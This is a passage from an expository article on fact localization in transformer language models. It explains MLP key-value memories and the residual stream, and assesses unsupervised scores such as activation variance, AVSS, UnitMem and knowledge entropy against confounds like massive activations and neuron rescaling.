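# Unsupervised heuristics for locating where a language model stores facts

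## What it means to say where a fact is stored

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and picks up facts in the process. After the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, a good model gives most of its probability to "Seattle". Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple, (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle), made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Training only adjusts the model's weights, a few hundred million to many billions of numbers, so the fact has to be in those numbers in some form.

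Fact localization is the attempt to identify which parts of a language model store a given fact. People want to know this so that they can correct an outdated fact, or remove a private address the model has memorized, by changing only a small part of the model. Most localization methods either interfere with the running model or work backwards from a known answer. Unsupervised heuristics instead use simple statistics, such as the size, variance or entropy of the model's internal activity, or the singular values of its weight matrices (roughly, how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions), in the hope that an unusual value marks where facts are stored. Experiments can test whether it does, but only once it is clear what "stored" means, and people use the word in several different senses.

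### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the 12-layer version of GPT-2). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "Needle" can include information from "Space". The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each token's vector separately.

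Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule for one token as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the vector after layer i, a(i) is what attention adds and m(i) is what the MLP adds. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities.

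Whatever layer 5 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. So finding "Seattle" in the hidden state at layer 20 is very weak evidence of which layer put it there.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

Most of the search for facts has concentrated on the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. The arithmetic inside one is short. Call the input vector x. The layer has a long list of key vectors k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and an equally long list of value vectors v₁, v₂, v₃. It takes the dot product of x with each key and passes the result through a nonlinear function f, which in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero:

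hᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The number hᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The output is then the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

There is often a constant bias vector as well, which many papers drop and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps. A neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector to the residual stream. This still holds for recent models, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes their neurons in the same way. Many of these models compute the activation as a product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the product is negative, the neuron subtracts its value vector. The 12-layer GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or about 37,000 in all. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 6,400, has about 307,000.

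Because contributions to the stream are added together, we can calculate a single neuron's effect on a particular word's score. If e is the output vector for "Seattle", neuron i adds hᵢ(e · vᵢ) to that word's score, ignoring the rescaling that most models apply to the stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, point out that the dot product e · vᵢ depends only on the weights, while the activation hᵢ depends on the input. The dot product determines the neuron's relative effect on each word, and the activation scales that effect for a given input.

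The names "key" and "value" come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which compared the MLP with the neural memory, an older design in which a network matches an input against a set of keys and returns a weighted mixture of the corresponding values. The formulas are almost identical, but only the neural memory requires the weights to sum to one. The similarity suggests reading each key as a detector for a pattern in the text, and the corresponding value as what the model should predict when that pattern appears.

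A resemblance between formulas proves little, so the researchers examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and found the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students who annotated these passages found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. For example, one key in the first layer was activated by text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer by passages about television shows. In general, keys in the lower layers were activated by surface patterns and keys in the upper layers by topics.

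The results for values were weaker. The test was whether the word a value vector scored highest was the word that followed the passage its key matched best. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. In the upper layers agreement rose to 3.5% of cells, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The 2022 paper used a looser criterion and got a stronger result. Annotators could match 55% of the words that value vectors scored highly to some recognizable concept, against 23% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 vector gave high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

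These results don't support the idea that each memory cell holds one fact. A typical input to the 16-layer model activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single cell in it. The annotators found text patterns and loose concepts, and neither study was designed to find a given triple in a given cell. The key-value reading makes MLPs a reasonable place to look for facts and explains why so many statistics are about hᵢ and vᵢ. But even if a neuron is associated with words for drinks, the claim that it stores a fact needs separate evidence.

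### Three claims that share one name

Suppose someone reports that the Space Needle fact is in layer 17. There are at least three things this could mean.

In the first sense, called representational localization, a fact is stored in a part of the model if it can be read from that part. A typical experiment trains a simple classifier to predict a landmark's city from the hidden states at layer 17. If the classifier succeeds on landmarks absent from its training data, the city can be read from that layer.

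Causal localization is the claim that intervening on a part of the model changes how the model expresses the fact. The best-known method is causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and then restores one clean internal state at a time to measure how far the right answer recovers. In a different, small-scale example, Arora and colleagues studied how a Llama model answers questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that carry out the step from city to state, and they could change the answer by changing these neurons' activations.

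Editable localization holds when changing only the weights in that part can alter the fact without badly damaging the model's other knowledge and abilities. For example, the edit might make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Locate-then-edit methods, which choose a location and then change only the weights there, rely on some link between this claim and one of the others.

The three need not go together, and in some cases they don't. Readability without causal importance is the easiest to get. The residual stream carries whatever earlier layers wrote, so a classifier can read the city from a hidden state that contributes nothing further to the answer. Geva and colleagues found in their 2020 study that for roughly a third of predictions, the top-ranked word in the stream already matched the final output in the bottom few layers, so one could read the answer at almost any depth.

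A part of the model can also affect recall of a fact without storing it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, switched off neurons in GPT-2 XL to make it forget particular memorized passages. Switching off neurons in the first layer was very effective, but it also worked on all the other passages, probably because later layers depend on basic processing in the bottom layers. An effect on the target fact is therefore evidence of where it is stored only if other facts survive.

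Editing is the most permissive of the three. In one test, Chang and colleagues got a model to memorize a sentence about something that became well known only in 2021 by training a randomly chosen 1% or 0.1% of its value vectors and freezing all other weights. The test added new information rather than replacing an old fact, so the parallel with editing is imperfect, but it does show that a successful edit alone is weak evidence of where a fact is stored. An edit at layer 17 supports a claim about layer 17 only if the same method, allowed a change of the same size, does worse elsewhere. Causal results don't seem to supply the missing evidence either. Chang and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Hase and others that success at editing and success at localization are uncorrelated.

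### Layers, neurons and directions

The answer also depends on the unit. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and about 307,000 neurons, so a layer is a much coarser unit than a neuron. A direction is in a way finer still, since it can be any weighted combination of neurons or of coordinates in the residual stream, and there are infinitely many. Something can be compact in one unit and spread out in another. When Chang and colleagues removed about 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL to erase a passage, removing neurons from 47 different layers damaged the passage more than removing the same number from any single layer above the first. The passage therefore looks spread over nearly the whole depth of the model, even though 300 neurons are only about a thousandth of the model's neurons.

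The usual argument against locating a fact in a single neuron is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this is possible if few features are active at once and the network can tolerate some interference. For example, a plane can represent three features as arrows of length one from the centre, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the dot product with its own arrow is 1 and with each of the others −0.5, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If two are active, each scores 0.5 and the third scores −1, so this still works, but the signal is weaker. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every score is 0. With three features and only two axes, at least one axis has to serve several features. A neuron that serves several features is polysemantic, meaning that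 it fires for unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, showed polysemantic neurons forming in small artificial networks and suggested that real models behave similarly, but called its results on the exact geometry much less certain to carry over.

In late 2026 several groups argued that this worry is overstated, at least for neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a related model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated that measurement on 23 open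 models and found more mixed results. Within a model family, the share of neurons needed per token falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises. The largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

We might expect neurons to be better units than the coordinates of the residual stream because the nonlinear function f acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons. Nothing comparable favours alignment with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues found that they needed about 100 times as many output coordinates as neurons to explain a grammatical behaviour.

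The dispute over superposition probably matters less for facts than one might think, because even a neuron with one clear job is not devoted to one fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The paper also reports that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If this is typical, a fact is a combination of many parts that the model also uses for other things, and a score that ranks neurons one at a time will tend to find the parts but not the combination.

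### What makes a heuristic unsupervised

An unsupervised heuristic is a score computed from the weights alone or from ordinary forward passes, which are runs of the model on text with nothing altered. It uses no interventions, no gradients (how fast an output changes as an internal number changes) and no labels for where the fact is stored.

One example is to run the model on a sentence and list the neurons that contribute most to the sum above, where the size of neuron i's contribution is |hᵢ| times the length of vᵢ. Another is knowledge entropy, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They ran 2,000 texts from the training data through a model, averaged each neuron's absolute activation, and computed how evenly the total is spread over the neurons in each layer.

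The contribution score depends on the sentence, so it can differ between the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, but it needs a text that mentions each. Knowledge entropy needs no facts, and it returns the same numbers whichever fact one wants to locate. At best, a score like that could find a region where facts in general are stored, and statistics of the weights have the same limitation.

These heuristics are attractive mostly because they are fast. Chang and colleagues timed five methods on a single memorized passage, using a model with 6.9 billion weights and one graphics card. The contribution score took about 0.3 seconds. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while scaling the activations from zero to their normal values, took 43 minutes, and removing every neuron in turn took eight and a half hours. The score's advantage was much smaller over learning a mask that switches off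 as many neurons as possible while keeping the passage intact, which took between 12 seconds and a minute. Gradient methods have also come to need less computation. The one that Arora and colleagues prefer needs a single backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

So speed is a weaker argument than it was, except for very large models or scans over millions of texts. The better argument is that a statistic over general text can be computed without knowing the facts beforehand. Someone auditing a model for private information can't list everything it may have memorized, so they can't rely on methods that start from a known answer.

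| Family of methods | Forward pass | Known answer | Gradient | Intervention on activations | Trial edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (singular values) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Activation statistics (size, variance, entropy) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Gradient attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some versions | No |
| Learned masks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablation and causal tracing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
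| Editing at each candidate layer | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |

### What a heuristic has to get right

A statistic, however little compute it takes, can be used to locate facts only after someone has shown that its high or low values coincide with stored facts. Three kinds of test can show this.

One way to test a heuristic is to check whether it recovers a known location. The experimenter plants a piece of information in weights chosen in advance, as Chang and colleagues did, and measures what share of those weights the heuristic picks out. This is the only test where the right answer is known. But ordinary training may distribute facts differently from artificial planting, and some of the chosen weights may end up contributing nothing.

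A claim about where a fact is stored can also be a prediction about the effect of ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component. If the heuristic picks out certain neurons, ablating them should damage the model's recall of that fact but not of unrelated facts. Setting activations to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers set them to their average value instead.

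The third test is whether the statistic predicts where edits work. One applies the same editing method at every layer, measures how well each edit succeeds, and checks whether the statistic ranks the layers in the same order. This test matters most to anyone who wants to use the heuristic for editing models, and a statistic that passes the other two may still fail it.

In each case the heuristic has to beat two simple baselines, random choice and layer depth alone. A random 1% of neurons will contain about 1% of the planted ones. Layer depth is harder to beat because almost everything in a transformer changes with depth, so two unrelated quantities can rise and fall together across layers. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, the number of active neurons falls towards layer 10, which is also where topics overtake surface patterns. Low activity would therefore be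 no better a sign of semantic knowledge than any other quantity that dips at layer 10. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem in their planting test by scattering the planted weights at random over all layers and making every method choose the same share of neurons in each, so that knowing the depth doesn't help. A test that compares whole layers can't do this, so the heuristic has to improve on a prediction that uses only the layer's number.

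## Size and variance of activations

In the key-value interpretation of the MLP, a large activation means that the input matched a key well, so facts may be stored where activations are large or vary a lot. Several metrics are based on this idea, and they often give conflicting results.

### Energy, variance and contribution

The activation energy of an MLP layer on one token is the squared length of its activation vector:

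‖h‖² = h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + …

The energy of a single neuron is the average of hᵢ² over many inputs. Its variance is the average of (hᵢ − μᵢ)², where μᵢ is the neuron's mean activation. Multiplying out the square and averaging gives the mean of hᵢ² minus μᵢ², so

mean of hᵢ² = variance of hᵢ + μᵢ²

A neuron with an energy of 9 might therefore have an activation of 3 on every input, or of zero on most inputs and a very large value on a few. In the first case it adds the same vector whatever the text is about, which can't help the model tell the Space Needle from the Eiffel Tower. This is a reason to prefer variance to energy, although grammar, topic and position in the sentence also make activations vary.

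Unlike these two scores, the contribution score, |hᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖, uses the value vector. Chang and colleagues average it over the tokens of the memorized text that the model has to complete.

Here is a small example with three neurons and four inputs, of which only the fourth mentions the Space Needle.

| Neuron | Activations | Length of value vector | Energy | Variance | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
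| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A has the highest energy, B the highest variance and C the highest contribution. Someone looking for the Space Needle fact would probably start with B, the only neuron active on just the fourth input. Measuring contribution on that input alone still ranks C above B, because C adds a vector of length 10 and B adds one of length 4. But B might instead be responding to landmarks in general, or to an odd comma in the fourth text.

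The contribution score also does not account for the direction of the vector a neuron adds. A neuron can add a long vector that has no effect on the model's score for "Seattle", or one that another neuron cancels. On planted facts, the contribution score does better than random choice but worse than learned masks.

The same formulas for energy and variance apply to the MLP's inner activations, its output and the hidden state. These vectors have different problems, so a claim that a layer has "high activation variance" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the vector.

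### The Activation Variance-Sparsity Score

*AVSS* (2024) introduced the Activation Variance-Sparsity Score (AVSS), the best-developed layer score of this kind. *Layer Importance and Hallucination Analysis in Large Language Models* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the score and tested it further.

1. Run N inputs through the model and record the layer's activation aⱼ for each. The formula treats this as a single number, although a layer has thousands of activations, and it leaves open how to combine them.
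2. Compute the variance σ² of these N numbers.
3. Compute the sparsity S, the share of the N numbers whose absolute value is below a small threshold ε.
4. Divide: AVSS = σ² / S.
5. To compare layers, divide each layer's score by the sum over all layers.

A layer with a variance of 2 scores 4 if its sparsity is 0.5 and 20 if its sparsity is 0.1. If no activation is below ε, the sparsity is zero and the score is undefined. A cumulative version adds up the normalized scores from the first layer to the current one, and both papers suggest pruning layers where this sum is low. Taken literally, this would always remove the first layers, since a sum of positive numbers can only grow. Song and colleagues' algorithm returns the individual scores, which make more sense for ranking.

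The main AVSS experiment removed the lowest-scoring layers from several models, cutting between 12.5% and 25% of the weights, and compared the damage with that from three other importance scores. AVSS did best in nine of twelve comparisons. For example, Llama-8B's score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, fell from 0.541 to 0.512 with AVSS and to 0.481 with the best alternative. In the other three comparisons, two of the alternatives beat AVSS. In one of these comparisons, Llama-7B on text from Hacker News, perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) rose from 6.37 to 7.46 with AVSS but only to 6.89 with a gradient-based score. The results table doesn't include random removal or a rule based on depth alone.

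Song and colleagues also ranked the layers by testing each one in turn. The six layers that seemed most dispensable in these tests differed noticeably from the six chosen using AVSS, yet Song and colleagues report better results with the AVSS selection. This is possible because the best layers to remove together may not be the best to remove individually. But the difference between the two selections suggests that AVSS is a poor guide to how much an individual layer matters.

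These results are weak evidence about where a model stores facts. The tasks were judging sentiment, predicting text and answering SQuAD questions, and SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. A model could lack the fact of where the Space Needle is and still score as well on SQuAD. The layers that matter most for these tasks may matter because they process grammar or context.

The extension to hallucination comes closer, since it uses datasets such as TriviaQA that do ask for facts. It adds to the variance the absolute difference between the variance on hallucinated and on other outputs, and does the same for sparsity:

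(σ² + |σ²(hallucinated) − σ²(other)|) / (S + |S(hallucinated) − S(other)|)

The score is no longer unsupervised, because someone has to label outputs as hallucinated. Song and colleagues then gave the high-scoring layers of GPT-2 extra training, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 0.521 to 0.538. Their table compares this with other ways of handling hallucination, but not with the same training applied to low-scoring layers, so the choice of layers may have contributed nothing. The layer-by-layer figures are also hard to trust, because accuracy, coverage and two measures of calibration for layer 1 are all exactly 0.021 on each of four datasets.

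### UnitMem and LayerMem

A better score for facts would favour neurons like B, which are active on one input and silent on the rest. For images, such a score exists. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector, which had learned from images without labels. Training of this kind uses randomly altered copies of each image. For a unit u (a neuron, or a channel in a convolutional layer), they average the activation over altered copies of each image. They then take the highest of these averages, μ(max), and the mean over all the other images, μ(rest):

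UnitMem(u) = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

The result is 0 if every image activates the unit equally and 1 if only one image activates it. In the example above, treating each input as one image, A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 0.5. The formula requires non-negative activations, so it would have to be modified for the gated neurons of recent language models.

LayerMem, their score for whole layers, requires a second encoder g that never saw image x in training. Let D(f) be the average distance, at the chosen layer, between the vectors that the original encoder f gives to two altered copies of x, and let D(g) be the same for g. An encoder that has memorized x should place the copies closer together than one that hasn't. LayerMem is the average over images of

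(D(g) − D(f)) / (D(g) + D(f))

This needs no labels and no gradients, but it does need another training run, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

In an encoder with eight convolutional layers, LayerMem rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the last. But each layer's output depends on the layers before it, so Wang and colleagues also computed the increase at each layer, which was between 0.027 and 0.034 throughout. Memorization is therefore spread almost evenly, and the last layer scores highest mainly because of its position. Highly memorizing units appeared in every layer, including the first. In a small vision transformer, memorization was somewhat more concentrated. In the last block, the MLP added 0.022 and the attention layer added 0.010.

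Two experiments tested UnitMem. The first trained single units on one image and confirmed that their UnitMem scores rose, a small version of the planting test. The second removed 10% of all units and measured how well a simple classifier could still use the encoder's output. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 49.2% when the removed units had the highest UnitMem, to 56.8% when they were chosen at random and to 62.6% when they had the lowest. Depth explains part of the gap between high-scoring and random units. Removing 10% of the units from each layer separately shrank that gap from 7.6 to 5.1 percentage points.

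This evidence is better than the evidence for AVSS because it includes a random baseline and a partial control for depth. But the second test measured general accuracy, so it can't show whether the encoder forgot the particular images that the removed units responded to.

UnitMem would also be difficult to apply to language models because a fact, unlike a training image, can occur in many texts. Suppose we add a fifth text, also about the Space Needle, and neuron B again has an activation of 4. The link between B and the Space Needle is now stronger, but B's UnitMem falls from 1 to (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Grouping texts by fact would solve this, but someone would first have to know which facts to look for.

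### Hidden states grow with depth

Any comparison of layers by size or variance also has to deal with the fact that hidden states tend to get longer through the network. If r is the hidden state and u is a layer's update, then

‖r + u‖² = ‖r‖² + 2(r · u) + ‖u‖²

When the update is unrelated to the hidden state, the middle term is about zero and the energy grows by ‖u‖². The energy shrinks only if the update points against the hidden state strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh ‖u‖². *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes this argument and reports that hidden states in standard models can become up to 120 times as long as in a design that avoids the effect. Growth can also be built into the weights. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) found that in GPT-2 models the matrices that write to the residual stream get larger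 with depth, while those that read from it mostly stay constant after the first layers. In GPT-2 XL, hidden states grow by roughly 4.5% per layer for much of the network, which compounds over 36 layers to nearly five times the length and about 24 times the energy.

The hidden state's extra length has little effect on what the next layer computes, because current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention and MLP layer. But a later update of the same size changes the hidden state's direction less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems rather than factual prompts. The hidden state grew rapidly and the updates grew more slowly, so their relative length dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. Ranking layers by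 the energy of the hidden state therefore favours late layers, while ranking them by the relative size of the update favours the first half.

The design of the model also affects how fast the variance grows. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes a scheme in which each layer learns to scale down what it reads and scale up what it writes. The scheme quadrupled the final variance of the residual stream in a standard 1.3-billion-weight model, and raised it by a factor of 94 in a model that also normalizes each layer's output. The last layer of the second model is unlikely to have stored 94 times as much as a result.

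### Massive activations

Activation size is also very uneven within a layer. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden state of a short text in the middle of LLaMA2-7B. The four largest of its roughly 40,000 values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. The paper calls such large values massive activations. The percentiles it lists imply that these four values account for more than 95% of the total energy, so a score based on that energy depends almost entirely on them.

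LLaMA2-7B has four very large activations that depend very little on the text's content. They occur in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero at layer 2, where they first appear, average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%, and perplexity became infinite. Setting them instead to their average over 100 texts gave an accuracy of 68.9%. The model depends on these values being present but not on their differing between texts, so they work like a constant bias. They are high-energy and ablation shows they are essential, but they store no particular fact.

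Massive activations seem to be a problem for variance too, even though variance ignores constants. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that they contribute little variance because they stay roughly constant. That is true relative to their size, but it doesn't seem to hold in absolute terms. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a standard deviation of 141 across texts, with a mean of 2,557, while a typical activation had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the variance of the largest was about 220,000 times as large. Pooling all tokens makes the problem worse, because the same coordinate is enormous on the first token and ordinary on most others.

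Massive activations also distort comparisons between layers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through several Llama and Qwen models and found the same pattern in each. One or two early layers add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late layers cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. The energy of the hidden state is therefore high across all the middle layers, even though those layers contribute almost nothing to it. Someone who expected to find facts in the middle of the network could easily mistake this high energy for evidence that they are stored there.

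A few neurons cause the initial jump in activation size. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.2-1B often meaningless sequences of five random tokens. The MLP in the second layer still produced massive activations on the first token, and its output there was almost parallel to the value vector of a single neuron, number 1417. In five other models, two or three neurons together produced the massive activations, always in one of the first five layers. On the first token, the contribution score would rank neuron 1417 at the top of its layer whether the input was a sentence about the Space Needle or gibberish, so the score would not prevent someone from mistaking this neuron for one that stores a fact.

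Leaving out the first token helps, but in some models massive activations also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". In GPT-2, Conjecture found a few outlier coordinates that are large on every token and in every layer, so leaving out tokens can't avoid them. Sun, Chen and colleagues found similar coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, 10 in one and 25 in the other, none of which coincided with the coordinates of the massive activations. A careful analysis would have to exclude or standardize both the massive activations and the outlier coordinates. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma 3 that exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. The square of an activation reaches that limit when the activation is only 256, so one should compute energies in a format with a wider range.

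Training settings and architecture strongly affect how large massive activations are and where they occur. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak and cut its energy to a quarter. They also found that, within one model, the three largest coordinates were the same for ten unrelated passages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they hold specific facts. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had none of their three largest coordinates in common, but this proves little by itself, since facts may also end up in different places in different training runs. *Massive Activations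 in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less computation. When ordinary attention layers were rare, massive activations appeared in the layers just before them, so their location depended on how the layers were arranged.

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* that unusually large values in the queries and keys, which attention uses to match tokens with each other, are critical for using information given in the prompt, rather than for retrieving knowledge stored in the weights. This is the most direct evidence about very large values and knowledge, but it concerns a different part of the model.

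### Rescaling a neuron without changing the model

Even without outliers or growth, the energy and variance of an MLP neuron would be questionable, because one can change them at will without changing what the model does. Take an MLP whose nonlinearity f is the ReLU, the simple one that turns negative numbers into zero. For any positive number c, f(cz) = c f(z). Now multiply a neuron's key by c (and its input bias, if it has one) and divide its value vector by c:

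new activation: f(x · ckᵢ) = c hᵢ

new contribution to the output: (c hᵢ)(vᵢ / c) = hᵢvᵢ

Multiplying a neuron's activation hᵢ by a positive constant c and dividing its output vector vᵢ by c doesn't change the vector the neuron adds on any input, so the model's predictions are identical. But the mean square and variance of the activation both become c² times as large. The contribution score stays the same, since c|hᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖/c = |hᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖.

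The gated MLPs of recent models have two sets of input weights per neuron. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls them the gate and the linear input. If g is the gate vector, u the linear input vector and s a smooth nonlinearity, the activation is

hᵢ = s(g · x) × (u · x)

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying u by c multiplies the activation by c, and that dividing the value vector by c cancels this exactly. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that rescaling the gate, however, changes the function, because s(cz) is not c × s(z). For the same reason, the argument is only approximate for GPT-2, which has no gate and uses a smooth nonlinearity instead of the ReLU.

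In the example with three neurons, suppose we triple neuron C's input weights and divide its value vector by three. Its activations become 0, 6, 0, 6. Its energy rises from 2 to 18 and its variance from 1 to 9, so it now ranks first on both, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Doing this to every neuron in a layer raises the whole layer's energy and variance. AVSS, if computed on these activations, would rise even more than the variance, because fewer activations would be below the fixed threshold ε. UnitMem would not change, because c cancels in the ratio. Scores computed on the hidden state would not change either, because the MLP's output is the same, but they have the problems with growth and outliers.

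The scale of a trained neuron isn't arbitrary, but there is no reason to read it as a sign that the neuron stores a fact. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found that models which compute the same function at different scales can train very differently afterwards. In one 48-layer model, a rescaled copy trained in the ordinary way ended with a perplexity 34.8 points higher than one whose training corrected for the rescaling. Weight decay also favours a particular scale. When one weight vector, u, is multiplied by c and the other, v, is divided by c, the penalty is c²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/c², which is smallest when the two rescaled vectors have the same length. This preference depends only on the size of the weights and would be the same whatever the neuron stored.

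Multiplying a neuron's energy and variance by ‖vᵢ‖² makes both independent of c, and the corrected energy is the neuron's average squared contribution. With the original numbers, the corrected energies of A, B and C are 9, 4 and 50, and the corrected variances are 0, 3 and 25. C now ranks first on every score, even though B is the only neuron whose activity is specific to the Space Needle. An experimenter could use the corrected scores to compare fairly how much neurons write, but would still need a separate measure of how specific a neuron's activity is to one fact.

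## Entropy of activations, representations and predictions

Energy and variance measure how large activations are and how much they change, while entropy measures how evenly something is spread. For probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on that add up to one, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

Entropy is zero when one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. It reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n probabilities are equal, so four equal probabilities give 2 bits.

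Dividing each number in a list of non-negative numbers by their total turns the list into probabilities, so researchers have applied the entropy formula to very different things inside a language model. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a layer uses its neurons. Matrix entropy measures how many directions a set of hidden states points in. Entropy-Lens measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are at each layer. One of these entropies can be high while another is low. For example, a layer can use all its neurons about equally while the model gives almost all the probability to one next token.

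### Knowledge entropy

Kim and colleagues divide each neuron's average absolute activation, āᵢ, by the layer's total:

pᵢ = āᵢ / (ā₁ + ā₂ + ā₃ + …)

The entropy of these shares is the layer's knowledge entropy, and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. Neurons A, B and C from the earlier example have average activations of 3, 1 and 1. Their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits out of a maximum of 1.58.

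The main experiments used OLMo, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. It fell in every layer, with the largest drop in the last layer. The trend was the same on three collections of text.

The fall was small, though. In the smaller model the total stayed between about 143.3 and 143.9, using natural logarithms. That model has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, so the largest possible total is 16 × ln 8,192, or about 144.2. Even at the end of training, the activity was about as spread out as if 7,750 neurons in each layer were equally active and the rest were inactive.

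It is probably so close to the maximum because the averaging is done before the entropy is computed. If four neurons each respond to a different one of four texts, every neuron has the same average, so the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. The entropy would also be 2 bits if all four neurons responded equally to every text. Knowledge entropy therefore can't distinguish a layer in which every neuron responds to only one fact from a layer with no specialization.

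Kim and colleagues mainly studied how well models learn new facts. They trained several OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and things. They then measured how much the log-probability of correct answers about the invented subjects improved, and how much performance fell on six general tests. A checkpoint from step 118,000 improved by 25.2% and lost 10.5%, while the final checkpoint, from step 738,000, improved by 18.8% and lost 19.5%. Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting.

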